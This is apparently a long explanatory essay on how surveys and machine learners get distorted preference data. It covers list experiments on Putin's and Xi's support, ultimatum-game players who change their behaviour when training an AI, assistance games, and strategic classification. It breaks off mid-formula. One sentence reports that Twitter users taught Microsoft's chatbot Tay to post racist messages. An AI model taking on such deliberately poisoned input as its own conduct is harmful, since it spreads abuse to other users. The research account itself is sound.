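In a 2015 survey in Russia, Frye and colleagues used Fidel Castro as a placebo because respondents had no obvious reason to lie about him. One group counted how many leaders they supported from a list of Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela, and the other did the same with Castro added to the list. Asked directly, 60 percent of respondents supported Castro, but the list estimate was nine points lower. Frye and colleagues attribute such gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. The evidence was still thin when they reported it in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, because the confidence interval for the nine-point gap included zero.

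It became much stronger when Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. The authorities jailed him when he returned to the country in January 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2020 and 2021, lists put Putin's support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers, and in some waves as low as 40 percent. On their own, these figures would suggest that many Russians had begun to hide their opposition. But the placebo gaps had grown as well:

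| Politician and date | Asked directly | By list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% | −23 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | −12 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

Brezhnev led the Soviet Union until 1982, and Grudinin is a businessman who ran for president as a Communist. If fear explains Putin's gap, then Russians were afraid to admit disliking Brezhnev and Castro but felt free to admit supporting Navalny, who had just gone to jail. Frye and colleagues think it is simpler to assume that the lists undercounted nearly everyone. In that case Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though the researchers do not rule out that some people hid their views. If the list undercounted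 Navalny too, its estimate of his support should have been lower than the direct one. It wasn't, so he may have been much more popular than the polls suggested.

The placebo measures how much the method of asking lowers reported support. If this deflation takes 22 points off every politician's figure, Putin's true support in June 2021 was 46 + 22 = 68 percent, almost exactly the direct figure. The same correction for June 2022 gives 63 + 14 = 77 percent, seven points below the direct figure, a difference well within the sampling error. Frye and colleagues also tried a list of statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", instead of politicians. With that list, Putin's support fell to 55 percent and Castro's gap grew to 31 points, so the corrected figure for Putin is 86 percent.

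All of these corrections assume that deflation is the same for every politician. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since Grudinin lost 12 points and Brezhnev 22 in the same month. Frye and colleagues concede that the lists cannot measure anyone's popularity if deflation varies between politicians in an unknown way. The lists could still measure changes in popularity if deflation stayed constant over time. Both methods showed a sharp rise in Putin's support after the invasion, which suggests that the rise was real.

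Nobody has established what causes the undercounting. The interviewers switched from paper to tablets between 2015 and 2020, but Frye and colleagues do not know whether that mattered. A related project with an online sample found the opposite error, an overcount for Putin. This makes it hard to apply the Castro correction to the surveys about China and the war, which were both online. The ten-point gap on the war is about the size of Castro's in 2015, so alone it is weak evidence of fear. The contrast between cautious and bold respondents is better evidence, because undercounting would explain it only if cautious people undercounted more than bold ones.

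Deflation, the undercounting that makes list estimates too low, cannot explain one result from China, in which the list estimate was much higher than the direct one. When Carter, Carter and Schick asked people directly, only 8 percent of those who said they would not protest gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. It is still unclear how much of the nearly 30-point gap in support for Xi is due to deflation. A placebo list in the same survey would help to settle this.

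### Counts that give a person away

A list hides a person's answer only if their count is neither zero nor the maximum. If a Russian who supports none of the four politicians truthfully answers "zero", the interviewer learns that they do not support Putin. Such a person may say "one" to be safe, which researchers call a floor effect. If 5 percent of the people who saw Putin's name did this, his estimated support would rise by 5 points.

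The ceiling effect is the same problem at the highest possible count. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) describes it for characteristics that people want to hide, where anyone who says yes to every item on the longer list has admitted to the sensitive one. On a list about a ruler, the full count is the safe answer, so a nervous opponent might give it to avoid appearing disloyal.

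Floor effects were a concern in Russia, where most politicians are unpopular and the average respondent in 2015 supported only about one of the three on the short list. Frye and colleagues checked by asking about those politicians directly, and found little evidence that floor effects had much influence on their estimates. The check matters because deflation lowers a ruler's estimated support while floor effects raise it, so a list estimate close to the direct answer could mean that people were honest or that the two errors canceled out.

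Chapkovski and Schaub tried to avoid full counts by putting the war on a list with cash payments to poor families, the legalization of same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. Few Russians support all of these, and only 3 percent of respondents gave the full count of four. A longer list would hide individual answers better, but it would add noise and, if Frye and colleagues are right about deflation, increase undercounting. In 2014, Tian proposed replacing the harmless items with a count that has no fixed maximum. For example, people could report the number of phone calls they made yesterday, plus one if they oppose the ruler. No total would then reveal that someone opposes the ruler, although a total of zero would reveal that they don't.

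### Randomized response

Warner (1965) proposed the first method of this kind, which hides the answer behind a random device. Each respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. With probability p it lands on the statement "I oppose the ruler", and otherwise on "I do not oppose the ruler". The respondent says whether the selected statement is true, without revealing which one it was. If π is the share of people who oppose the ruler, the share who say "yes" is

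λ = p·π + (1 − p)·(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose the direct statement comes up 70 percent of the time (p = 0.70) and 42 percent of people say "yes". Then the share who oppose the ruler is π = (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 percent. If p were one half, the denominator would be zero and the answers would contain no information. At p = 0.70, they contain less information than honest answers to a direct question would, so the margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people is about eight points instead of three.

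With the spinner, unlike a list, no one ever has to give an answer that proves opposition, but an answer can still raise suspicion. For an observer who knows the 30 percent figure, a "yes" raises the probability that the person is an opponent from 30 to 50 percent, and a "no" lowers it to 16 percent. If a government punishes people on suspicion, opponents still have a reason to say "no" whatever the spinner shows, and the estimate is very sensitive to such answers. If one person in five always said "no", the share of "yes" answers would drop from 42 to about 34 percent and the estimate from 30 to 9 percent. If three in ten did so, the estimate would be negative.

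Computer scientists have generalized Warner's idea as local differential privacy. Each person's device adds randomness to an answer before sending it, so people do not have to trust the collector with their true answers. The definition requires that no report be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under any other, where a smaller ε means more privacy. In the example, an opponent says "yes" 70 percent of the time and everyone else 30 percent, a ratio of 2.33, so ε is about 0.85. A spinner has one advantage over software, which is that people can watch it turn, whereas someone who answers on a phone has to trust whoever wrote the program.

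Both list experiments and randomized response estimate what share of a group holds an opinion, and they protect people by not revealing what any one person thinks. This limits their use for an AI assistant serving one particular user. Asking that user the same question many times, with a new spin each time, could remove nearly all of that protection. If the user answered "yes" seven times in ten, the probability that they opposed the ruler would be about 93 percent. The assistant can safely learn only what people like this user tend to want.

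### People with no opinion to hide

In 2024 Levada's monthly polls put approval of Putin at 85 to 87 percent, according to IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet. In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, the sociologist Grigory Yudin argues that the debate over whether such figures are honest wrongly assumes, as Kuran's theory does, that everyone has a political preference and either states or hides it. In his view, many Russians avoid having one because they believe that nothing can be changed and that politics only causes trouble. When an interviewer at the door asks about Putin, they take the question as a request to show loyalty, so they make up a suitable answer on the spot. If he is right, these respondents are not lying, and a list experiment will not find a hidden opinion because they don't have one.

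Yudin also cites work by Graham Robertson, who found that support for Putin correlates strongly with agreement with statements such as that any other government would be worse. This kind of approval resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting what they want to what seems possible. A learner that treated it as enthusiasm would overestimate people's willingness to defend Putin. Yudin says politicians were surprised in August 2024, when Ukrainian troops entered the Kursk region and few Russians rallied to defend him.

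Yudin's objection is a strong argument against reading 85 percent as devotion, but a weaker argument that the answers contain no information. If answering were an empty ritual, the results should stay about the same, yet the share of Levada's respondents who said they supported Putin rose from 63 percent in early 2021 to 84 percent in June 2022. Yudin could reply that people's sense of what was expected of them had also changed.

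In survey experiments in 2020 and 2021, reported in *How Popular Is Putin Really*, Buckley, Marquardt and Reuter found that Russians who thought Putin's support was declining became less likely to support him themselves, and not merely because they were saying what others wanted to hear. Kuran's 1989 model treats private preferences as given, but these results suggest that some people learn what they want from others' opinions, a possibility Rasmusen had raised. If so, even when a learner removes the pressure by guaranteeing perfect secrecy, the opinions it records will still depend on how popular the ruler appears to be.

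### Relationships estimated from false answers

Governments and researchers often care more about what raises support than about how high it is. If everyone exaggerated their trust in officials by the same amount, a comparison between people who receive a benefit and those who do not would still be accurate. Li and colleagues show that some people exaggerate more than others and that the effect on such comparisons is hard to predict.

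Suppose that 25 percent of people trust local officials, whether or not they receive a new pension. If another 15 percent of recipients falsely claim to trust officials, and only 5 percent of non-recipients do, the survey will record 40 percent trust among recipients and 30 percent among the rest, and the pension will appear to increase trust. If non-recipients exaggerate more, it will appear to reduce trust. A researcher would have to know who falsifies to predict the direction of the error, and Li and colleagues found that earlier Chinese studies disagree about this, especially on age. The studies suggest that educated, urban and richer people are less likely to refuse a sensitive question and more likely to answer it falsely. A learner therefore cannot use a group's refusals to estimate how much that group falsifies.

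Li and colleagues compared two large Chinese surveys. The 2014 survey asked people directly to rate their trust in county officials. The 2015 survey asked people how many groups on a list they trusted. The list included doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and half the sample also saw county officials on it. In the 74 prefectures that both surveys covered, 37.8 percent of people trusted officials according to the direct question, compared with an estimated 23.4 percent according to the list question. In the direct answers, people with health insurance or a pension trusted officials significantly more than people without. In the list answers, these differences were close to zero or negative, and none was significant. A government that trained a system on the direct answers would conclude that social insurance increases trust in local officials, and might spend heavily on that basis.

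The comparison is limited because the two surveys reached different people in different years, and because list estimates are so noisy that they could miss a small real effect. Artificial deflation could also explain part of the 14-point difference in trust. It would distort the relationships only if it differed between people with and without benefits, and nobody has tested whether it does.

Direct questions can also hide or reverse a difference between groups. Li and colleagues reanalyzed a survey from Sri Lanka in which the list answers showed that Tamils with ties to rebel groups were more likely to have suffered sexual violence during the civil war. The direct answers showed no such difference. In the Chinese surveys of Carter, Carter and Schick, ethnic minorities reported more support for Xi than the Han majority did when asked directly, but the list answers showed support about 20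 points higher among the Han. Carter, Carter and Schick attribute the reversal to minorities' greater fear of repression.

Researchers who have only direct answers can sometimes correct for exaggeration. They can follow the same people over time and relate changes in their trust to changes in their benefits, which cancels out the exaggeration if each person exaggerates by the same amount each time. They can also compare people just below and just above 60, the age at which rural residents become eligible for a pension, assuming that turning 60 does not itself make people more afraid. When Li and colleagues tried both methods on the 2014 survey and its successors, the apparent effect of the rural pension fell to about zero, as in the list data. Matching recipients with similar non-recipients did not remove the effect. Statistically filling in missing answers did not help either, because it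 leaves false answers unchanged.

The first repair depends on fear staying constant, so it is least reliable when a government becomes more repressive. A researcher who followed the same Russians from 2021 to 2022 would see their stated support for Putin rise after the invasion. But the researcher could not tell from their direct answers how much of the rise came from the war and how much from the growing danger of criticizing it.

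## Bargaining players who know they are training an AI

A Russian who answers a survey about the war may fear prison. People who play an online bargaining game for a few cents have nobody to fear, but they too behave differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices.

In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares. Otherwise neither gets anything, so the responder has some power despite being the weaker party. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30 percent. One prominent explanation is that low offers make them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

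In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether responders play differently when they are training an AI. They analyzed responses from 213 online participants, who each received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another participant. They randomly assigned 110 players to a training condition and told them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session. These players saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 players were told nothing about training.

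Players who were training the AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but treated fair offers ($4 to $6) no differently. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference. The extra rejections cost the players very little money. At the end, a computer drew one round and players received 5 percent of what they had earned in it, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, and less than a cent on average. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, as Treiman and colleagues point out, so the effect might disappear if a rejection cost a day's pay.

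The follow-up session paid three times as much per dollar, so these players may simply have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. A second experiment, with 335 players, therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, and about as often as players who expected to face the AI themselves. Both training groups accepted slightly fewer fair offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. They seem to have applied a stricter standard of fairness, which had not happened in the first experiment.

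Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments in which players again rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from the training. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, the results were much the same in a version where nobody in the study would ever meet the AI.

### What a learner would infer

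Suppose, with invented numbers, that responders accept a $3 offer 70 percent of the time in ordinary play and 50 percent of the time when they are training an AI. Under the logit rule, the ordinary rate implies that they value $3 about 0.85 units more than nothing, and the training rate implies a difference of zero. A learner that took the training data as ordinary preferences would conclude that people are indifferent between $3 and nothing. An assistant that bargained for them on this basis would turn down deals they would have been happy to take.

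The same data would have a different effect on an AI that makes the offers. Suppose it keeps whatever the responder doesn't get, and picks the offer that earns it the most on average:

| Offer to responder | AI's average earnings, ordinary data | AI's average earnings, training data |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.70 × $7 = $4.90 | 0.50 × $7 = $3.50 |
| $5 | 0.95 × $5 = $4.75 | 0.95 × $5 = $4.75 |

The AI would offer $3 if trained on ordinary data and $5 if trained on data from players who knew they were training it. If those players wanted to make the AI fairer, they succeeded. Their choices are reasonable evidence of how they want an AI to treat people but poor evidence of what they would accept, so a developer has to decide which of these to learn from the data.

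In Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Treiman gives the example of self-driving cars. People who knew they were training one might drive more carefully than usual. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned only from careful driving could be more dangerous than one that had learned the local habit. The people training the car might want it to be careful, but their driving wouldn't teach it how other drivers behave.

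### Teaching, looking fair, or being reminded

The players may have wanted to teach the AI fairness, or they may have wanted to look fair to whoever was watching. Another possibility is that the mention of training reminded them that they cared about fairness.

To test whether players were reacting to the feeling of being observed, the researchers removed the webcam icon. Players who were training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer, according to Government Technology. This shows that the icon was not causing the effect, but it is weaker evidence against a general concern for appearances. The players still knew that an AI would learn from their choices, and participants in any online study can assume that researchers will see their data. A better argument against this motive is that rejecting offers is an odd way to look fair, since rejecting $2 takes $8 away from the proposer, while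 accepting it harms nobody.

A wish to teach explains why people would pay to improve an AI that only others would meet. Treiman and colleagues also considered a more self-interested explanation, that players trained the AI well for strangers because they hoped strangers would do the same for them. The version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI counts against this hope for reciprocity. It also counts slightly against a wish to teach, since the lesson would benefit nobody in the study, although players may have imagined that someone would use the AI elsewhere.

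In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the task may just have brought out the players' natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they may not have had a plan: "They could just be taking the easy way out." The researchers had not asked the players about their motives.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), used a game in which the selfish strategy conflicted with the fair one. The AI was learning to respond to offers instead of making them, and in a later session it would face proposals from the player or from other participants. A player who cared only about money should have accepted low offers, both to earn something immediately and to teach the AI to accept low offers, which the player could exploit later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that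 people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate strategy. The result is good evidence that players were not simply greedy, but it does not show whether they were acting on intuition or trying to teach the AI, because someone who wanted the AI to refuse unfair offers would also have rejected them.

In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some players could choose whether to let an AI learn from their choices, and whether to read about how their data would train it for future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the details. Players who agreed without reading behaved much like players who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the details rejected unfair offers more often. This suggests that a vague sense of being recorded, or the mere mention of AI, is not enough to change how people play.

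This supports the teaching explanation, since readers had learned whom their teaching would affect. But they had chosen to read the notice, and people who do so may already have been more concerned about fairness. The earlier experiments do not have this problem because they randomly assigned people to be told about training. The studies provide strong evidence that the information changed behavior, but weaker evidence that it did so by making people want to teach.

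In a cleaner test, researchers would tell every player that the AI learns only from rounds marked with a star. Players who want to teach the AI would reject more unfair offers in the starred rounds and play the others as usual, but a reminder about fairness should affect both kinds of round.

### When the change outlasts the training

Players in the 2024 study came back two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. The researchers told them they were no longer training an AI, but those who had trained one before kept playing as they had in the first session. Treiman and colleagues infer that the new behavior had become habitual.

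This is a problem for the simplest correction, in which a developer might switch the training off, tell users so, and treat what they do next as the baseline. In the invented example, players accept $3 half the time during training. If they still accept it half the time afterward, the developer will estimate that there was no distortion and wrongly conclude that 50 percent is the undistorted rate. If the rate rises only to 60 percent, the correction removes about half of the distortion. The developer cannot tell from these figures how much distortion remains.

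It also matters why the behavior persisted. Players may have disbelieved the announcement, or the familiar screen may have reminded them of the first session. They may have formed a habit that would fade in a month. Or they may have come to care more about fairness, in which case the old acceptance rate no longer reflects what they want, and correcting back to it would be a mistake. This last explanation is plausible. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an ultimatum experiment in which people answered unfair offers before and after learning another person's preferences. What they learned carried over to the final phase, even though every offer in that phase appeared to come from a different stranger. A five-minute game in which players rehearse a principle themselves might have a similar effect.

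Measuring people before they begin training would avoid the problem if they had never trained an AI before. That condition is getting harder to meet because so many people already try to steer the recommendations they get. A control group that knows nothing about the training also works, and Treiman and colleagues used one in all their comparisons. But outside the laboratory, privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and ask for consent.

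*Opting In?* suggests that disclosure leaves most users uninformed because they do not read it. In a second experiment, a detailed notice and a brief one produced similar reading times and similar changes in behavior, so changing the notice's length would do little to help. The data therefore mix two groups who play differently. Suppose that a fifth of users read the notice and accept a $3 offer half the time, while the rest accept it 70 percent of the time. The overall rate is then 66 percent, which is close to ordinary behavior, but a system that builds a profile of each user would still misjudge the readers. Recording who opened the notice would identify the readers but would not show how they would have played without reading it. To learn that, the developer would need to choose at random which users must read the notice.

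### Games in which teaching helps

The bargaining players had to guess how the AI would use their choices. An assistance game removes this guesswork by treating the person and the machine as partners who both know that the machine is learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At each step, the human and the robot see the state of the world, s, and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward:

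R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only some idea of which values of θ are likely. Because the robot earns the human's reward, it has an incentive to learn θ and the human has an incentive to teach it, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

In the paper's coffee example, a robot that watched someone make coffee could infer that the person wanted coffee. The robot must then aim to maximize the person's reward rather than want coffee itself. Watching someone make coffee efficiently would also teach it less than being shown where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate, or being able to ask about the button with the steam symbol. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread much of this teaching as an inefficient way to get coffee.

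Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a simulated navigation task, as in their paperclip example, that a demonstrator who acts as if alone teaches poorly. A demonstration that visited both areas of high reward taught the robot more than an expert's direct route to the better one. The observer effect improves the evidence here because the person changes their behavior to make it more informative.

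These results describe the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance. A real robot must work out how a particular human is behaving. Malik and colleagues found a way to solve such games with exponentially less computation, and their method no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational. The method still needs a model of how the human chooses, and that model can be wrong about whether the human is teaching.

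### When the machine is wrong about the teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a person who is simply pursuing a goal for a teacher, or the reverse. A "literal" robot assumes the person is simply pursuing a goal, while a "pedagogic" robot assumes the person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is forbidden, the person always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, someone who isn't teaching takes either route equally often, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

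Now the person takes the pavement. If the robot began with even odds that grass is allowed, a literal robot lowers the probability to one third, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was teaching, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak but in the right direction. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic robot has become certain without good reason and may never check.

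Milli and Dragan proved that the same ranking holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Writing U for that payoff, with the human's behavior first and the robot's assumption second, they showed that

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pedagogic)

The left inequality holds because a pedagogic robot, by definition, responds as well as possible to a teacher. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as someone who isn't teaching does, since that is the purpose of teaching. The right one holds because a literal robot responds as well as possible to someone who isn't teaching. So wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that they are not.

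They then tested both robots on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid of tiles in three colors toward a goal worth 10 points. Each color was either safe or lost the person 2 points per tile, so the robot had to choose between eight possible sets of rules. In half the experiment, people simply played the game. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. When teaching, people often visited several safe colors and walked in loops over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe.

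The pedagogic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. Real teachers were less consistent, and the teaching model fit only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, which was still better than the literal robot's. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody had identified.

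A more accurate model of people does not necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model that mixed teaching and ordinary behavior. The model predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's guesses about the rules did not improve.

They explain how this can happen with a small example. Three people want A and six want B. Two of the A group take the left path and one takes the middle, while two of the B group take the middle and four take the right. In a model that matches these frequencies, a third of each group takes the middle path, so a robot that starts with even odds between A and B learns nothing from seeing someone there. A less accurate model, in which two thirds of the B group take the middle path, leads the robot to put the chance that the person wants B at two thirds. That happens to be correct, since two of the three people on the middle path want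 B. The accurate model does worse only because the robot's starting odds are wrong, and the other model's error compensates for them. A developer who tests a model only by how well it predicts behavior would not notice either problem.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defends robots that expect to be taught. It argues that they respond more to what the human does, and so give the human more control over the outcome, whether or not their model of the human is accurate. It also says that literal robots are overconfident, the reverse of what happens in the grass example. The disagreement may arise partly because Milli and Dragan scored robots on whether they identified the right rules, while the newer paper focuses on how far a person can steer the robot. A robot that reacts strongly to a misleading action may also react strongly to a correction, which is valuable as long as the person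 is there to make one.

The theorem requires the human and the AI to share a payoff, but an AI that keeps the rest of the $10 is the bargaining player's opponent. The ranking therefore doesn't justify telling developers to take every rejection literally. Even when a machine has no stake of its own, its users may not agree on what it should learn. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. An assistance game with one human and one robot doesn't represent the other users who saw those messages.

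Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach rather than better at guessing whether someone is teaching. In the bargaining game, that could mean asking players directly what the AI should offer, so that they don't have to reject $3 to teach it that. It could also mean telling players how the AI learns. Treiman and colleagues did not do this, but they expect that players would adapt to the information, and might reject even more offers if they heard that the AI was trying to maximize its own earnings.

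## Job applicants who adapt to an automated judge

Someone who applies for a loan or a job usually has more at stake than a bargaining player and no wish to teach the system anything. The field that studies such applicants, strategic classification, takes its name and standard model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper begins with the finding that students from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its students, but parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

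### Publishing a rule and anticipating the response

In the model, an institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants according to their data. An applicant whose true data are x can present different data y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximize

(value of acceptance, if the rule accepts y) − c(x, y)

The institution succeeds when it makes the correct decision for the applicant's original data. It knows how hard it is for applicants to change their data, predicts how they would respond to each possible rule, and publishes the rule that would succeed most often. Applicants respond only after the rule is published, which reflects a power asymmetry because they can adapt to the rule but cannot negotiate it.

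Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, that raising their score reduces their payoff by 4 per unit, and that a lender wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 0.5. If the lender sets the cutoff at 0.5, an applicant with a true score of 0.3 loses 0.8 by raising their score to the cutoff and gains 1 from being accepted. Everyone with a true score of at least 0.25 can reach the cutoff without a net loss, so the lender accepts many people it wanted to reject.

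Now suppose the lender sets the bar at 0.75. For an applicant with a true score of x below the bar, the cost of reaching it is 4 × (0.75 − x), which is at most 1 if x is at least 0.5. Everyone from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore moves up to exactly 0.75, assuming that those who break even choose to move. Nobody goes higher, because that would cost more and gain nothing, and nobody below 0.5 has reason to move. The lender therefore accepts exactly the people it wanted.

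Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, the problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable, under a standard assumption about hard problems. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier even with only a rough guess at the spammers' costs and a small amount of gaming.

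### Why correct decisions are not enough

The lender's decisions are right, but its records no longer contain any scores between 0.5 and 0.75. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a quarter of all applicants now have a score of exactly 0.75, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. This is pooling, caused here by a reward. The lender can tolerate it because it only has to approve or reject applicants, and it should approve everyone in this group.

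Inferring preferences requires estimating how much people want something. Suppose the score measures how much an applicant likes analytical work, and an employer with the same costs uses the same bar. A developer later trains a careers assistant on the employer's records. People above 0.7 would be happiest analyzing data all day, while people between 0.5 and 0.7 would prefer a job that also involved customers. The records show 0.75 for the whole crowd, so the assistant recommends data analysis to all of them, which is wrong for four out of five.

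If the developer knows the costs, it can work out that true scores in the crowd lie between 0.5 and 0.75 and average about 0.63, but it can't tell which applicant has which score. More applicants under the same rule would only make the crowd larger. Lowering the bar to 0.6 would separate some of them, since a person at 0.65 would have no reason to move. But the employer would then also accept people with true scores as low as 0.35, and it has no reason to make worse decisions to improve the data for somebody else's careers assistant.

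The crowd does reveal one preference, but only one: its members wanted the job enough to make the effort to adapt. The records also accurately reflect the preferences of people who were too far below the bar to try, so the developer learns most about the preferences of applicants the employer rejected.

### Applicants with higher costs

The lender's perfect result depends on raising a score costing every applicant the same amount. If it costs some applicants 8 per unit, only those among them with true scores of at least 0.625 can afford to reach the bar. A higher-cost applicant with a true score of 0.6 stays at 0.6 and is rejected, while a lower-cost applicant with a true score of 0.5 shows up as 0.75 and gets the loan. The records rank these two people in the wrong order. A learner that took scores at face value would conclude that the higher-cost applicant was less capable or, in the employer's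 case, less interested.

Adapting may be a heavy burden even for applicants who succeed. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted. With the bar at 0.75 and scores spread evenly, the burden is 0.25 for people whose cost is 4 per unit and 0.5 for people whose cost is 8. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can improve on the accuracy of its naive rule only by increasing this burden. If one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, the gap between their burdens grows as well.

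Adapting to an algorithm can be harder for some people than for others, for many reasons. Rich people can buy followers on social media, while others have to attract them. Self-published romance authors have traded tips in private chat groups on how to influence Amazon's book recommendations. An author outside those groups would have to discover the same tricks alone.

A higher threshold can also burden one group more than another when raising a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If lenders raised the threshold to counter gaming, creditworthy Black applicants would therefore tend to need to gain more points than creditworthy white applicants. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues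 assumed how hard it is to gain a point, so the data support the direction of the effect more than its size.

A developer can try to measure how hard each behavior is to change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment that did this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders often judge borrowers by how they use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use, and they paid participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. Participants changed their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Complicated patterns, such as how much call length varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

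Björkegren and colleagues then built decision rules that allowed for these costs and offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants knew the details of the rule, standard methods lost 23 percent of their predictive performance on average, while the new method lost about 8 percent.

This improves on the union example, in which the learner could not separate the worker's wishes from the manager's threat. Here the researchers added rewards of known size and measured how much behavior changed. But the estimates describe people earning a small bonus. Someone who urgently needs a loan might go to more trouble, and faking a habit could become much easier once somebody writes an app to do it. The method also gives less weight to behavior that is easy to fake, but it does not recover what each person would have done if nobody had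 paid them.

### Retraining the rule

Many companies do not anticipate gaming. They keep the rule secret and refit it when it stops working, which Björkegren and colleagues call the industry approach. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of what happens after such refitting. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which the data change because applicants respond to the rule.

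If D(θ) stands for the data that people produce under a rule θ, retraining repeats one step:

θ(next) = the rule with the lowest error on D(θ(now))

Suppose the lender starts with its bar at 0.5, and people with true scores below 0.5 always default. Applicants with true scores from 0.25 to 0.5 raise their scores to the bar, get loans and default. The lender sees that borrowers with a score of exactly 0.50 are bad risks and raises the bar to 0.51, so applicants from 0.26 upward gather there instead. It keeps raising the bar by 0.01 at a time until it reaches 0.63. The applicants gathered at the bar then have true scores from 0.38 to 0.63, and slightly more than half of them repay. The lender stops there because, as far as it can tell from its data, a higher bar would exclude more good borrowers than bad ones.

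| Bar | True scores of those who move up to it | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all applicants | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the naive choice | 0.25 to 0.50 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.63, where retraining stops | 0.38 to 0.63 | 12% | 0.07 |
| 0.75, anticipating the response | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0% | 0.25 |

Perdomo and colleagues call a rule like the bar at 0.63 performatively stable, meaning that once people have responded to it, no other rule does better on the resulting data. A performatively optimal rule, like the bar at 0.75, has the lowest error when each rule is measured on people's responses to that rule. The two rules are close when people respond only weakly and the error rises steeply away from its minimum.

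Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

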